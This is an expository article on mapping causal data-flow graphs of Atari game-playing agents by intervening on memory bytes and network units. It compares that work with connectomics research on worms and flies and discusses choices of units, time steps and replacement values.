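# Recovering causal data-flow graphs of game-playing agents by intervention

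## What a causal data-flow graph of an agent is

A causal data-flow graph shows which parts of a working system affect which others. Its nodes are units of the system (bytes of memory, transistors, artificial neurons or groups of neurons), and an arrow from unit J to unit K means that changing J changes K. The name comes from software engineering, where a data-flow graph shows which component passes data to which. *Dataflow graphs as complete causal graphs* (Paleyes, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a graph can also serve as a causal graph if it includes every input and connection.

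A game-playing agent is a program that takes in what a game displays and outputs moves. It is usually a neural network trained by trial and error, with the score as reward. Training produces a network that plays well, but not an explanation of how it does so. A causal data-flow graph is one form that explanation could take, and neuroscientists draw comparable maps of nervous systems.

### The agent, the game and their separate memories

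An agent and its game form a loop. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, wrote it as four equations:

$$w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \omega) \qquad o_t = O(w_t, \omega)$$

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, o_t, \omega) \qquad a_t = A(m_t, \omega)$$

At step $t$ the game has a state $w_t$, which follows from its previous state and the agent's last action. The game turns that state into an observation $o_t$, usually a screen. The agent combines the observation with its previous internal state to get a new internal state $m_t$, then computes the action $a_t$ from $m_t$. The random seed $\omega$ is the number from which a program generates all its apparently random choices.

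Much of the research uses the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software through which most agents play its games. The agent observes a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and its action is one of 18 joystick inputs. The console's working memory (RAM) holds 128 bytes, which game programmers used to store variables such as the position of a figure, the clock or the current room. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) identified such variables in 22 games, including the ball's position in Pong and Breakout.

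The RAM is the game's memory, and an agent that plays from the screen never reads it. The agent's memory, if it has one, consists of activations, the numbers its units hold, carried forward from one step to the next. An agent might need memory in Pong, for example, because a single screen shows the ball's position but not its velocity. The standard deep Q-network, which estimates the long-term score of each possible action, avoids this problem by taking the last four screens as input. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, instead fed their network one screen at a time and replaced one of its layers with a recurrent layer, whose units receive their own earlier activations as input. The image-processing layers cannot extract velocity from one screen, so any information the network has about motion must be in the carried activations. Hausknecht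 and Stone found individual recurrent units that respond when the agent misses the ball or when the ball bounces off a paddle.

They also describe the 128 bytes of RAM as the full state of an Atari game, which is a slight overstatement. When the Arcade Learning Environment saves a game, it stores the processor's registers and address counters along with the RAM. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) also describes the console's timer and a picture chip with its own registers. This matters to anyone who treats RAM as a closed system. For example, *Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) reports a network trained to predict every bit of the next RAM state from the current RAM and the action, assuming the transition is deterministic. That assumption holds only to the extent that nothing else affects the next state.

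An agent can also store information in the game's state. Déletang and colleagues built a maze in which a floor tile at the entrance indicates which way to turn at the far end, where the tile is out of view. They trained one agent with a recurrent layer and another without any internal memory. In undisturbed play, both turned the right way with a probability of about 0.98 or more. The memoryless agent walked along one wall or the other depending on the cue, so its position stored the cue. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall midway, the recurrent agent still reached the correct end with probability 0.996, but the memoryless agent's probability fell to 0.107 with one cue and 0.004 with the other.

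### Structural causal models, interventions and edges

A structural causal model gives such a push an exact meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry traces the field to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, with Judea Pearl's work among the major modern statements. The model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes it:

$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)$$

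$PA_i$ are the parents of $X_i$, the other variables that enter its function, and $U_i$ is whatever comes from outside the model, such as noise. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the graph. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows how a neural network fits this definition. The input data are the outside variables, the activations and outputs are the $X_i$, and the network's arithmetic supplies the functions. The paper studies a language model, but the same mapping works for other deterministic networks. For an agent coupled to a game, the outside variables are the starting state and the random seed.

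An intervention, written $do(X = x_0)$, deletes the function for $X$ and puts a constant $x_0$, the replacement value, in its place. This removes the arrows into $X$, because its parents no longer affect it, but leaves the arrows out of $X$. Every other variable still follows its own function. An intervention doesn't have to be a human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry defines it as a causal process that comes from outside in the appropriate way. In a simulated agent, it is a line of code that overwrites a number while the program runs.

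To measure the effect, the experimenter compares the altered run with a baseline run that has the same start and random numbers but no intervention. Otherwise, chance alone could make the runs differ. Matching runs this way is much easier with simulated agents than with animals. The Atari emulator that Maier and colleagues used as their reference is deterministic given the cartridge, the actions and the seed, and the Arcade Learning Environment can restore a saved game exactly. The experimenter must also restore the activations the agent carries from one step to the next, since the game's save file does not contain them.

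There is an edge from J to K if some replacement value for J makes K differ from its value in the baseline run. In a deterministic system, a single difference establishes the edge. A run with no difference is much weaker evidence that there is no edge, because another replacement value, or the same one at another moment of the game, might have changed K. Textbook definitions are narrower. *CauScale* (2026), a paper on inferring causal graphs from data, draws an arrow only for direct causal influence, whereas a measured edge from J to K may run through units in between. Distinguishing direct from indirect influence takes further experiments.

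### Unrolling the graph over time

Structural causal models normally use graphs without cycles, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to where it began. A recurrent agent has cycles inside its network, where J can feed K while K feeds J. It also has a cycle through the game, because the agent's action changes the screen it receives next.

Giving every unit a separate node for each time step removes these loops. J at step 5 influences K at step 6, which influences J at step 7, so the loop between them becomes a chain. The loop through the game also becomes a chain, from $m_5$ to $a_5$, then to $w_6$, $o_6$ and $m_6$. Every arrow now leads from an earlier computation to a later one.

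Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, had to deal with such loops in a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor design behind the Atari 2600, running Donkey Kong, Pitfall and Space Invaders. Changing one transistor can affect more and more others and eventually the first transistor itself. They therefore compared the altered and unaltered runs only over the first half-tick of the processor's clock after each change.

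Unrolled graphs get large quickly. Bellemare and colleagues capped an episode at five minutes of play, or 18,000 frames, so one node per RAM byte per frame makes 2.3 million nodes, not counting the agent's. Folding the copies back into a single node per unit and labeling each arrow with its delay makes the graph readable, but it no longer shows when during the game an arrow was active.

### Why recordings mislead

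Correlations between units recorded during ordinary play can't always show which units drive which, although recording takes less work than intervening and the correlations are easy to compute. Suppose that the ball's horizontal position B drives two units of an agent, with J = 2B and K = B + 5, so that the units are perfectly correlated. A different network, in which J is still 2B but J alone drives K through K = J/2 + 5, would produce the same recording. Setting J to 0 distinguishes the two networks, because K stays at B + 5 in the first but becomes 5 in the second.

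| B | J, recorded | K, recorded | K after do(J = 0), if the ball drives K | K after do(J = 0), if J drives K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 30 | 60 | 35 | 35 | 5 |

A longer recording would not help, because the two networks match in every undisturbed game. Such cases are probably common. Hausknecht and Stone found that in a Pong network that received ten screens at once, nearly all the filters in the third image-processing layer track interactions between the ball and paddle. Units that share a cause like this will correlate whether or not they influence each other.

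The fact that J changes before K is weak evidence that J causes K. If J is in an early layer and K in a late one, J changes first even when both merely track the ball. Methods that infer causes from observations often assume what *CauScale* calls causal sufficiency, meaning that no unrecorded common cause affects several variables. Recording J and K but not the ball violates that assumption.

Déletang and colleagues measured how wrong an observer can be about what an agent responds to. One of their agents learned in mazes where the type of floor always matched the side the reward was on. When the reward was on the left, the agent went left with probability 0.996, so it appeared to seek the reward. When the reward's side no longer depended on the floor, that probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, because the agent had been following the floor. For a second agent, trained on all four combinations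 of floor type and reward side, the probability stayed at 0.996.

In another of their experiments, two agents step left or right at the same moment, and one copies the other except for an occasional random step. If the experimenters only observe, the probability that the blue agent is the leader stays at 0.5, however the two move. If they force the red agent left and blue goes right, the probability rises to 0.823; if blue also goes left, it falls to 0.361. Because some steps are random, it takes several interventions to identify the leader.

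Recordings still contain some information about causal influence. Wang and Kording trained a network to judge from recordings alone which transistors influence which, and it clearly beat standard statistical methods on transistors outside its training data. The training labels came from interventions on the same chip.

### Known weights, unknown traffic

A trained network still needs explaining even though its file of weights lists every connection. Researchers routinely treat the full computation as a causal graph, as *Look Before You Leap* (2023) does for language models. McGrath and colleagues note that their position is almost the reverse of the usual one in causal analysis, because they know the model "with complete certainty", can intervene as often as they like and can read every variable at once. But the parameters have no obvious meaning. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab calls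 this something of a paradox, since one can walk through every operation of a network and still not know whether it is safe to deploy. The problem also arises in systems that were not trained. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console from operations they knew completely, but still had to explain how the known program turns inputs into outputs.

The weights give the graph of possible edges, but the activations determine which of those edges carry information during play. For example, a unit might compute K = max(0, 0.8J − 3G), where G is a third unit. When G is 0, raising J from 1 to 2 raises K from 0.8 to 1.6, but when G is 1, K stays at 0 for both values of J. The weight on J is 0.8 in both cases, but this change in J affects K only in the first. Game programs also have edges that are used only some of the time. In Pong, the paddle's position affects the ball's direction only on the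 frames when the ball arrives.

The chip Wang and Kording studied has 3,510 transistors. A list of its wiring is available, but it doesn't show the direction in which influence runs. In the first stretch of play they examined, about 300 of some 36,000 pairs of transistors, under 1 percent, showed a causal effect. The number varied between games and between periods. They used a window of only half a clock tick, and a longer one would presumably have turned up more pairs, many of them linked indirectly.

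Knowing that an edge is in use leaves open how strong it is. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods for neural networks, express the influence of a unit $z$ as a difference in some output measure $m$ on the same input $x$:

$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here $z_1$ is the unit's natural value and $z_2$ is the replacement. The result depends on the choice of $z_2$ and $m$, so an edge has no single strength.

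It is even harder to determine what an edge is about. The Stanford AI Lab's post illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that a certain hidden unit holds the sum of the first two. We can test this by running the network on 1, 3 and 5, where that sum is 4, and replacing the unit's activation with the one it had on 4, 5 and 6, where the sum is 9. This is called activation patching. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 5 = 14, although neither set of inputs adds up to 14. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis, but establishing it requires the predicted and actual outputs to match on all inputs.

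## What connectomics contributes: maps of wiring and maps of effect

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of map of a nervous system, in which the lines stand for physical connections, correlations in activity, or the causal influence of one part on another. The encyclopedia article *Brain connectivity* cites 1994 work by Karl Friston for the distinction. The same three kinds of map exist for an artificial agent, though making them is very different.

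### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. In a brain, neurons signal to one another through contacts called synapses, and a map of all the synapses is a connectome. To make one, researchers usually cut a preserved brain into sections, often only tens of nanometers thick, image them with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron from section to section with software and human proofreaders (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). The review *Best of both worlds* explains that diffusion tensor imaging, a form of MRI, can trace connections in living people without surgery. An agent's structural connectivity is its weights, which anyone with the file can read.

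Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between recorded activities. Biswas and Shlizerman (2021), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, describe its simplest version, which has an edge wherever the correlation between two neurons exceeds a threshold. A third neuron that drives both will produce such an edge. Partial correlation is meant to correct for this:

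$$\rho(X_v, X_u) = -\frac{\gamma_{vu}}{\sqrt{\gamma_{vv}\gamma_{uu}}}$$

The $\gamma$ terms are entries in the inverse of the covariance matrix of all recorded neurons. The resulting partial correlation is the correlation that remains between $v$ and $u$ after subtracting what the other recorded neurons account for. It has no direction, and it can't correct for an unrecorded common cause. It can also create a false edge. Suppose A and B are independent, each with variance 1, and C is their sum plus independent noise of variance 1. A and B have a correlation of 0 but a partial correlation of −0.5, because at any fixed value of C, a higher A implies a lower B on average. Correlations between an agent's activations have the same weaknesses.

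Effective connectivity is the directed influence of activity in one place on activity in another. Functional connectivity doesn't show this influence, as Friston explains in a piece published by Serious Science. Brain imaging researchers often estimate effective connectivity by dynamic causal modeling, in which they fit their recordings with a model of how regions drive one another. The estimate depends on having the right model. Stimulating one neuron and recording the others measures influence more directly, and the counterpart in an agent is an intervention. The resulting effect map, also called an effectome when it describes a nervous system, is a causal data-flow graph that doesn't yet separate direct from indirect edges.

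| Connectivity | Meaning of an edge | Measurement in a nervous system | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Physical connection | Electron microscopy, diffusion imaging | Weights |
| Functional | Correlated activity | Recording | Correlations of activations |
| Effective | Changing one part changes the other | Stimulation, or a causal model fitted to recordings | Responses to interventions |

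### The worm's wiring diagram

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons, was the first animal with a complete wiring diagram. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) reconstructed the diagram from electron micrographs of serial sections. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) explains that the work was part of a program to understand how genes determine the structure of a nervous system.

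*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in the diagram of the ventral cord, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that a few reconstructed neurons were typical of the rest. Someone tracing a fiber through a long bundle of featureless fibers can also switch to another by mistake, according to OpenWorm's *White et al. 1986*. But the connections are largely the same from one worm to the next, so a diagram made from a few worms is useful for all of them.

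More basically, the diagram shows where neurons touch but not whether they excite or inhibit each other, or how strongly. Haspel, Baker and colleagues wrote in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) that nobody could yet simulate an entire nervous system, although much of the worm's connectome had been available since 1986.

Recent fruit fly models show how much a modeler has to add to a wiring map. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports simulations of two whole fly nervous systems, with 155,858 and 166,700 neurons. Each connection's strength is its synapse count multiplied by a fixed weight, and its sign comes from the chemical transmitter predicted for the sending neuron. When the simulation used the connectome of an earlier fly brain, a feeding neuron responded to sugar at 66.5 spikes per second, close to the published 67.0. With one of the two new connectomes,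 the response was about half as large. We can't determine from the wiring alone which figure is closer to a real fly's. *Connectomes*, a review, adds that errors in predicting transmitters carry over into the simulated activity, and that connection strength probably doesn't increase linearly with synapse count.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) measured the worm's effect map by stimulation. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons contain one protein that activates the neuron in response to light and another that glows more brightly when calcium rises, which indicates activity. Colored labels let them identify each neuron by name. They immobilized 113 worms and recorded each for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron, usually chosen at random, for 0.3 or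 0.5 seconds and recorded the responses of the others. They kept a trial only if the targeted neuron responded.

The experiment had no strict baseline run, because a worm cannot be recorded over the same half minute both with and without stimulation. Randi and colleagues instead compared each neuron's responses with its activity in recordings without stimulation. They counted a pair as connected if the responses differed reliably from that activity, after correcting for the number of pairs tested. They counted a pair as non-connected only if a second test showed the responses and the unstimulated activity to be equivalent to within 1.2 standard deviations. Many pairs passed neither test and stayed undecided.

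The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head, and includes 186 of the 188 head neurons. Of these pairs, 1,310 (6 percent) qualified as connected. Randi and colleagues call them "functionally connected", but in Friston's terms the connections are effective, and they include influence along every path between the two neurons. Connected neurons were on average 2.1 steps apart by the shortest route through the wiring. About 11 percent of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because a neuron that is already silent can't show a drop in activity.

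To test what the wiring predicts, Randi and colleagues simulated the worm's network, taking connection strengths from the connectome and inferring signs from gene expression. They stimulated the simulated neurons in the same way as the real ones. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Across all pairs, however, R² was below zero, meaning the predictions fit the measurements worse than assigning every pair the average response. When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, without allowing new connections, the agreement improved but remained poor.

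One reason is that neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing molecules such as neuropeptides that diffuse to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms in which much of this release is defective. The mutants had proportionally fewer connections, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it in normal worms strongly activated three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. Those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but not in mutants.

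The negative R² is not conclusive by itself, because the simulation may have used the wrong timescales or other parameters, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge. They also found many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse but no detectable effect, a finding that doesn't depend on the simulation. It is less surprising given that they counted a pair as wired if any one of four connectomes contained a single synapse between them. The RID result is the most convincing, because disabling the proposed route reduced the effect.

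The atlas also predicted the correlations in the worms' spontaneous activity better than either the synapse counts or the simulation did, particularly when the researchers drove a selected set of six neurons. Researchers have since begun comparing models with the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, stimulated its simulated neurons one at a time to produce an equivalent map.

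### Kording's case for systematic perturbation

Konrad Kording, who coauthored the transistor study described earlier and another on a microprocessor running games, thinks neuroscience has relied too much on recordings. He argues in *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans* that estimating influence from observed activity is "generally ill-posed", meaning that the data do not determine a unique answer. He wants a simulated nervous system that reproduces all of the worm's activity and behaviors, and the effect of any stimulation.

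The paper by Haspel and colleagues, of which Kording is the last author, contains the detailed argument. Suppose two neurons with activities $x_1$ and $x_2$ feed a third:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \text{noise}$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, you can recover only the sum of their weights from a recording. Weights of 3 and 0 would produce the same data as weights of 1 and 2. If the inputs are strongly but not perfectly correlated, you can in principle estimate each weight, but you need far more data. With variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.98, the sum of the inputs has a variance of 1.98 and their difference has a variance of 0.02 (both scaled to unit length). The number of observations needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the variance, so estimating the difference between the weights takes 99 times as much data as estimating their sum.

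Random stimulation fixes this by making the inputs vary separately. Adding independent stimulation of variance 1 to each neuron raises the two variances to 2.98 and 1.02, which reduces their ratio from 99 to about 3. In simulated 100-neuron networks, Haspel and colleagues found that longer recordings improved predictions somewhat and perturbations improved them much more.

They also estimated how much recording a worm would require:

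$$T = c^2 K \Delta t_0$$

$\Delta t_0$ is the time needed to characterize a neuron with one input, which Haspel and colleagues put at 10 seconds. $K$ is the number of parameters that describe a neuron, and $c$ measures how unequal the variances remain after stimulation. With $K$ = 10,000 and $c$ = 3, the total is 900,000 seconds. The paper converts this to 250 days, but it is 250 hours, or about ten days. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows $K$. Haspel and colleagues consider values from 1,000 to 100,000 plausible, which would put the total between 90,000 and 9 million seconds.

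The worm's 302 neurons form about 90,000 pairs, but Haspel and colleagues also want to stimulate combinations of neurons, because a neuron's response to one input may depend on another. They propose breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive, so most worms have only a few light-sensitive ones. They estimate that one automated setup could process about 50,000 worms a year.

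### Obstacles in living nervous systems

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at a resolution that shows individual spikes. Methods that cover more neurons generally give up speed, duration or signal quality. Haspel and colleagues want at least 10 images of the worm's whole nervous system per second, and preferably 100. Randi and colleagues took two per second, of the head only.

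Stimulating and recording every neuron in the same animal is harder still. The light used for recording can accidentally activate the neurons, and the added proteins can be toxic. *TWISP*, which describes the worm strain used for the atlas, explains that the usual combinations of proteins work poorly for this. Randi and colleagues used a drug to switch on the light-sensitive proteins only later in development, but the treated worms still crawled at an average of 0.02 millimeters per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The atlas describes immobilized animals from an unusually inactive strain, so normal worms may differ.

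Mapping structure has advanced faster than measuring effects. The fly simulations of 2026 used connectomes of whole nervous systems, but Haspel and colleagues thought it was not yet feasible to stimulate every type of neuron in a fly while recording the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues add that data on both wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare.

### What carries over to artificial agents

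Almost none of these obstacles apply to an agent running on a computer. The experimenter can record every activation and repeat any moment exactly, so they can compare each intervention with a baseline run instead of using the statistical comparison that Randi and colleagues needed. The experimenter can also set any unit to any value, whereas the light in the worm experiment could only activate neurons. Each intervention shows how all the other units respond, so 500 interventions are enough to test all 249,500 ordered pairs in a 500-unit network, for one replacement value at one moment of play.

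Repeating an intervention exactly removes noise, but its effect can still depend on what else is happening at the time. Responses in the worm varied from trial to trial in size and sometimes in sign, presumably in part because the worm's internal state had changed. Mapping an agent likewise requires interventions at many moments of play.

Kording's argument applies to agents only in part, since their weights are already known and only the effects during play have to be measured.

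The worm's neuropeptides have a loose parallel in the game. One unit can influence another through the agent's action and the next screen, even if no path of weights connects them. A map of the network's weights would not show that influence, much as the connectome does not show RID's influence on other neurons.

Some advantages of studying worms and flies have no equivalent in agents. Every worm has the same identifiable neurons, which is why Randi and colleagues could combine data from 113 animals into one atlas. In an artificial network, reordering the units of a layer along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so unit 17 in one trained agent has no natural counterpart in another. Each agent needs its own map unless researchers find a way to match the units. Cell types also give biologists clues about whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. In the fly simulations,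 a neuron's transmitter determines the sign of all its outgoing connections, but a unit in an agent can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others.

Anatomy also helps biologists decide where to look. In the worm, a neuron is less likely to affect another the more synaptic steps separate them, and matching neurons on the left and right are eight times as likely to be connected as a random pair. A fully connected layer offers no such guidance, because every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and the order of the units is arbitrary. Image-processing layers are a partial exception, because each unit's position corresponds to a region of the screen.

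## Choosing the units, the time step and the replacement value

Before changing anything inside an agent, an experimenter has to decide what counts as a unit, how often to record the units, and what to replace a unit's value with. Different choices can produce different graphs of the same agent.

### Bytes and bits of Atari memory

Each of the 128 bytes in the Atari 2600's RAM holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Setting each byte in turn to each of its 255 other values takes 128 × 255 = 32,640 interventions for one moment of play. The emulator that Bellemare and colleagues used can run 6,000 frames per second, so following each intervention for one frame would take under six seconds in total, plus the time to restore the saved game before each one.

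The harder problem is that a byte does not always correspond to one variable of the game. In *An archaeological examination of an Atari 2600 game*, Aycock and Copplestone (2018) reverse-engineered the maze game *Entombed* (1982). Its variables share the 128 bytes of RAM with the processor's stack, which holds temporary data such as the address to return to after a subroutine. Overwriting a return address could crash the game, which would reveal little about how the game works. The RAM also doesn't contain the picture, because the program draws each line by loading the picture chip's registers just before the television's beam gets there. Fixed data, such as the table that determines where walls go, is stored on the cartridge.

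Some variables are too big for a byte. *Entombed* stores its current random number in two bytes, W and X, which together represent the number 256W + X. The programmer intended each new number to follow from the last by

$$n_{t+1} = (5n_t + 1) \bmod 65536$$

If W is 0 and X is 50, the next number is 251, so W stays at 0 and X becomes 251. If the experimenter raises X to 52, the next number is 261, so W becomes 1 and X becomes 5. The number has risen by only 10, but the low byte has fallen by 246 and the high byte has changed too. With bytes as units, this looks like two unrelated effects. (The routine has a bug that often makes the high byte wrong by one, though not in this example.)

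Other variables are smaller than a byte. Eight bits describe each new row of the maze, one for each piece of wall. The program chooses each bit based on five others, two to its left and three in the row above. If a byte holds the whole row, a graph of bytes has only one edge from the old row to the new row, so the graph has to use bits to show which pieces of wall affect which.

Bits would be a poor unit for a position, however, because moving a ball one step, from 127 to 128, changes all eight bits of the byte. The best unit is therefore a bit for a flag, a byte for a small number and a pair of bytes for a large one. An experimenter without the program code can flip the bits of a byte one at a time. If the flips move an object by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the byte probably holds a number.

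### Agents that read RAM

Some agents receive the RAM instead of the screen. One agent in Bellemare and colleagues' 2012 tests received all 1,024 bits, plus the logical AND of every pair of bits, which added 523,776 inputs. It didn't generally do better than the agents that used the screen. In Boxing it scored 44, compared with 16 for the best screen-based agent, but in H.E.R.O. it scored 3,281, compared with 6,459.

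Neural networks later did better with the same information. In *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) trained networks on the 128 bytes and compared them with a basic deep Q-network that used only the screen. Their larger RAM network, with four hidden layers of 128 units, scored 178 in Breakout, 2,680 in Seaquest and 66 in Bowling, against 213, 1,808 and 54 for the screen network. Each score is from the network's best period of training, which favors networks with erratic scores, and those of the RAM networks were especially erratic.

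Such an agent appeals to an analyst mainly because its inputs are the game's own variables. A network that reads the screen must compute the ball's position from 33,600 pixels. A RAM-reading network receives that position at a fixed address, so an edge from that input to a hidden unit is easier to interpret. Sygnowski and Michalewski plotted the weights from each byte to the first hidden layer and concluded that bytes 95 to 105 matter most in Breakout and bytes 90 to 105 in Seaquest. However, a byte that never changes during play has no influence on how the agent's moves vary, even if its weights are large.

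Sygnowski and Michalewski also thought that their agents were unaware of things like the oxygen counter in Seaquest, where the player's submarine must surface before its air runs out. An intervention could test this, but the experimenter has to choose which copy of the counter's byte to change. Changing only the copy that the network receives tests whether the agent uses the oxygen level. Changing the console's RAM also gives the submarine more or less air, so the game itself may go differently.

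The RAM-reading agent's network receives each byte divided by 256, so flipping the highest bit changes the input by 0.5 and flipping the lowest changes it by 0.004. A flag stored in a low bit is therefore hard for the network to detect, even if it is important in the game. A graph of this agent also doesn't explain an agent that plays from the screen, because the two networks solve different problems.

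### Units inside a network

A neural network has no programmer who packed its variables, but training can produce a similar result. Suppose that two neurons of a Pong agent hold combinations of the ball's position $p$ and velocity $v$:

$$a_1 = p + v \qquad a_2 = p - v$$

If the position is 10 and the velocity is 2, the activations are 12 and 8. Later layers can recover the position as $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ and the velocity as $(a_1 - a_2)/2$. Setting only the first neuron to 0 changes both recovered values, the position to 4 and the velocity to −4. To change the position to 4 without changing the velocity, the experimenter must set both neurons, the first to 6 and the second to 2.

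Mueller and colleagues describe this as a common problem with single neurons. Neurons are easy to list and test one by one, but many respond to several unrelated things. If only a few concepts are active at a time, a network can even represent more concepts than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Testing sets of neurons doesn't necessarily help, because each neuron in a set may respond to other things as well. A layer of 128 neurons also has $2^{128}$ possible sets, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, which is far too many to test.

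Larger units are more practical for a first look because there are fewer of them to test. Replacing the output of a whole layer shows whether important information passes through it, but not what that information is or how the layer encodes it.

In an image-processing network, a channel is often a good compromise. The network computes a channel by applying the same small filter at every position on the screen, so the channel's activations form a coarse picture of where the filter detected its pattern, which an analyst can lay over the game. Replacing the entire channel tests the pattern everywhere at once, so the test cannot distinguish an enemy on the left from one on the right. Replacing a single position tests the pattern only there, but treating each position as a unit produces many more units. In either case, a channel, like a neuron, may respond to several patterns.

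Transformers, the type of network behind most language models and some chess agents, have attention heads that move information between positions. These positions are words in a sentence or, in some chess networks, squares on the board. Researchers can see where the information comes from and where it goes, but it is harder to tell what the information is, because a head's output is a list of numbers and the same head can have several functions.

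A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ in the Pong example. It can isolate a variable that no single neuron holds. The disadvantage is that there are infinitely many directions, so researchers have to find the useful ones by training, either on labeled examples or with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ as a sum of directions, of which only a few are active at once:

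$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

The $f_i$ are called sparse features. To intervene on one, the experimenter can add $(\tilde f_i - f_i)\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activations, where $\tilde f_i$ is the replacement value. Sparse features are often easier to label than neurons, but they depend on how the autoencoder was trained and leave out whatever it fails to reconstruct. Some variables also can't be captured by a single direction. Mueller and colleagues mention that language models represent days of the week in a circle, and an agent could plausibly represent an angle the same way.

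### The time step

The Atari draws 60 frames per second and its processor runs at 1.19 million cycles per second, so almost 20,000 cycles pass in each frame. An instruction takes at least two cycles, so the processor can run nearly 10,000 instructions per frame. If changing J affects K and K then affects L within the same frame, an experimenter who records once per frame sees K and L change together. The recording would look the same if J affected K and L separately.

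A coarse time step can also hide an edge. The random number routine in *Entombed* first copies W and X into two scratch bytes, Y and Z, which it later adds to the result. Changing Y between two calls of the routine doesn't affect W, because the routine overwrites Y before reading it. If you change Y after the copying but before the addition, W changes. An experimenter who can intervene only between frames would therefore never find the edge from Y to W.

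Agents usually act less often than the game draws a new frame. Sygnowski and Michalewski's agents, for example, normally chose an action every four frames. In Space Invaders, enemy shots appear only on every second frame, so an experimenter who keeps every fourth screen may never see them. Sygnowski and Michalewski knew of no comparable loss from skipping RAM states.

The natural time step is one layer when a network processes each screen in a single pass. All layers finish before the agent acts, so the first and last layers would appear to change simultaneously if time were measured in game steps.

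Recurrent agents may need a finer division, because some update their carried activations several times, in what are called ticks, before each action. Take an agent that acts after every third tick. Suppose K copies J's value from the previous tick, L copies K's, and J itself depends only on the screen. The experimenter changes J for the first tick only:

| Tick | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed | Same as baseline | Same as baseline |
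| 2 | Same as baseline | Changed | Same as baseline |
| 3, agent acts | Same as baseline | Same as baseline | Changed |

Recording every tick reveals the chain from J to K to L, while recording only when the agent acts shows an edge from J to L and misses K. It is therefore safer to record at the finest step at which one unit can influence another, as Wang and Kording did with their half-tick window, and merge steps afterward, although this produces more data and a larger graph.

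### The catalog of replacement values

Let $a(x)$ be a unit's activation on input $x$, and $\tilde a$ the replacement value. For an agent with memory, $x$ includes the activations carried over from earlier steps. The main options are:

| Replacement | Formula | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\tilde a = 0$ | What changes if the unit is at zero? |
| Mean | $\tilde a = \mathbb{E}[a(X)]$ | What changes if the unit stays at its average whatever happens in the game? |
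| Noise | $\tilde a = a(x) + \varepsilon,\ \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | How sensitive are other units to random errors in this one? |
| Bit flip | $\tilde b = 1 - b$ | Does this bit matter at this moment? |
| Resampled activation | $\tilde a = a(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random | What changes if the unit has its value from an unrelated moment of play? |
| Matched counterfactual | $\tilde a = a(\pi(x))$, with $\pi(x)$ a copy of $x$ altered in one respect | Does the unit carry information about that one difference? |

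Zero is not a special value in most networks. It is normal for a unit that is often silent, but if a unit always stays between 5 and 9, zero is far outside the range the later layers received in training. In RAM, a zero might mean the left edge of the screen or the loss of the last life. The mean can be just as unnatural. If a unit is at −1 when the ball is on the left and at 1 when it is on the right, its mean is about 0, which it may never reach in play.

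The effect of adding noise depends on $\sigma$. Too little noise may have no effect, and too much takes the unit out of its range. Flipping a bit always produces a valid byte, but the new value may be meaningless in the game. For example, flipping the highest bit of a ball's position could move the ball from 60 to 188, beyond a wall.

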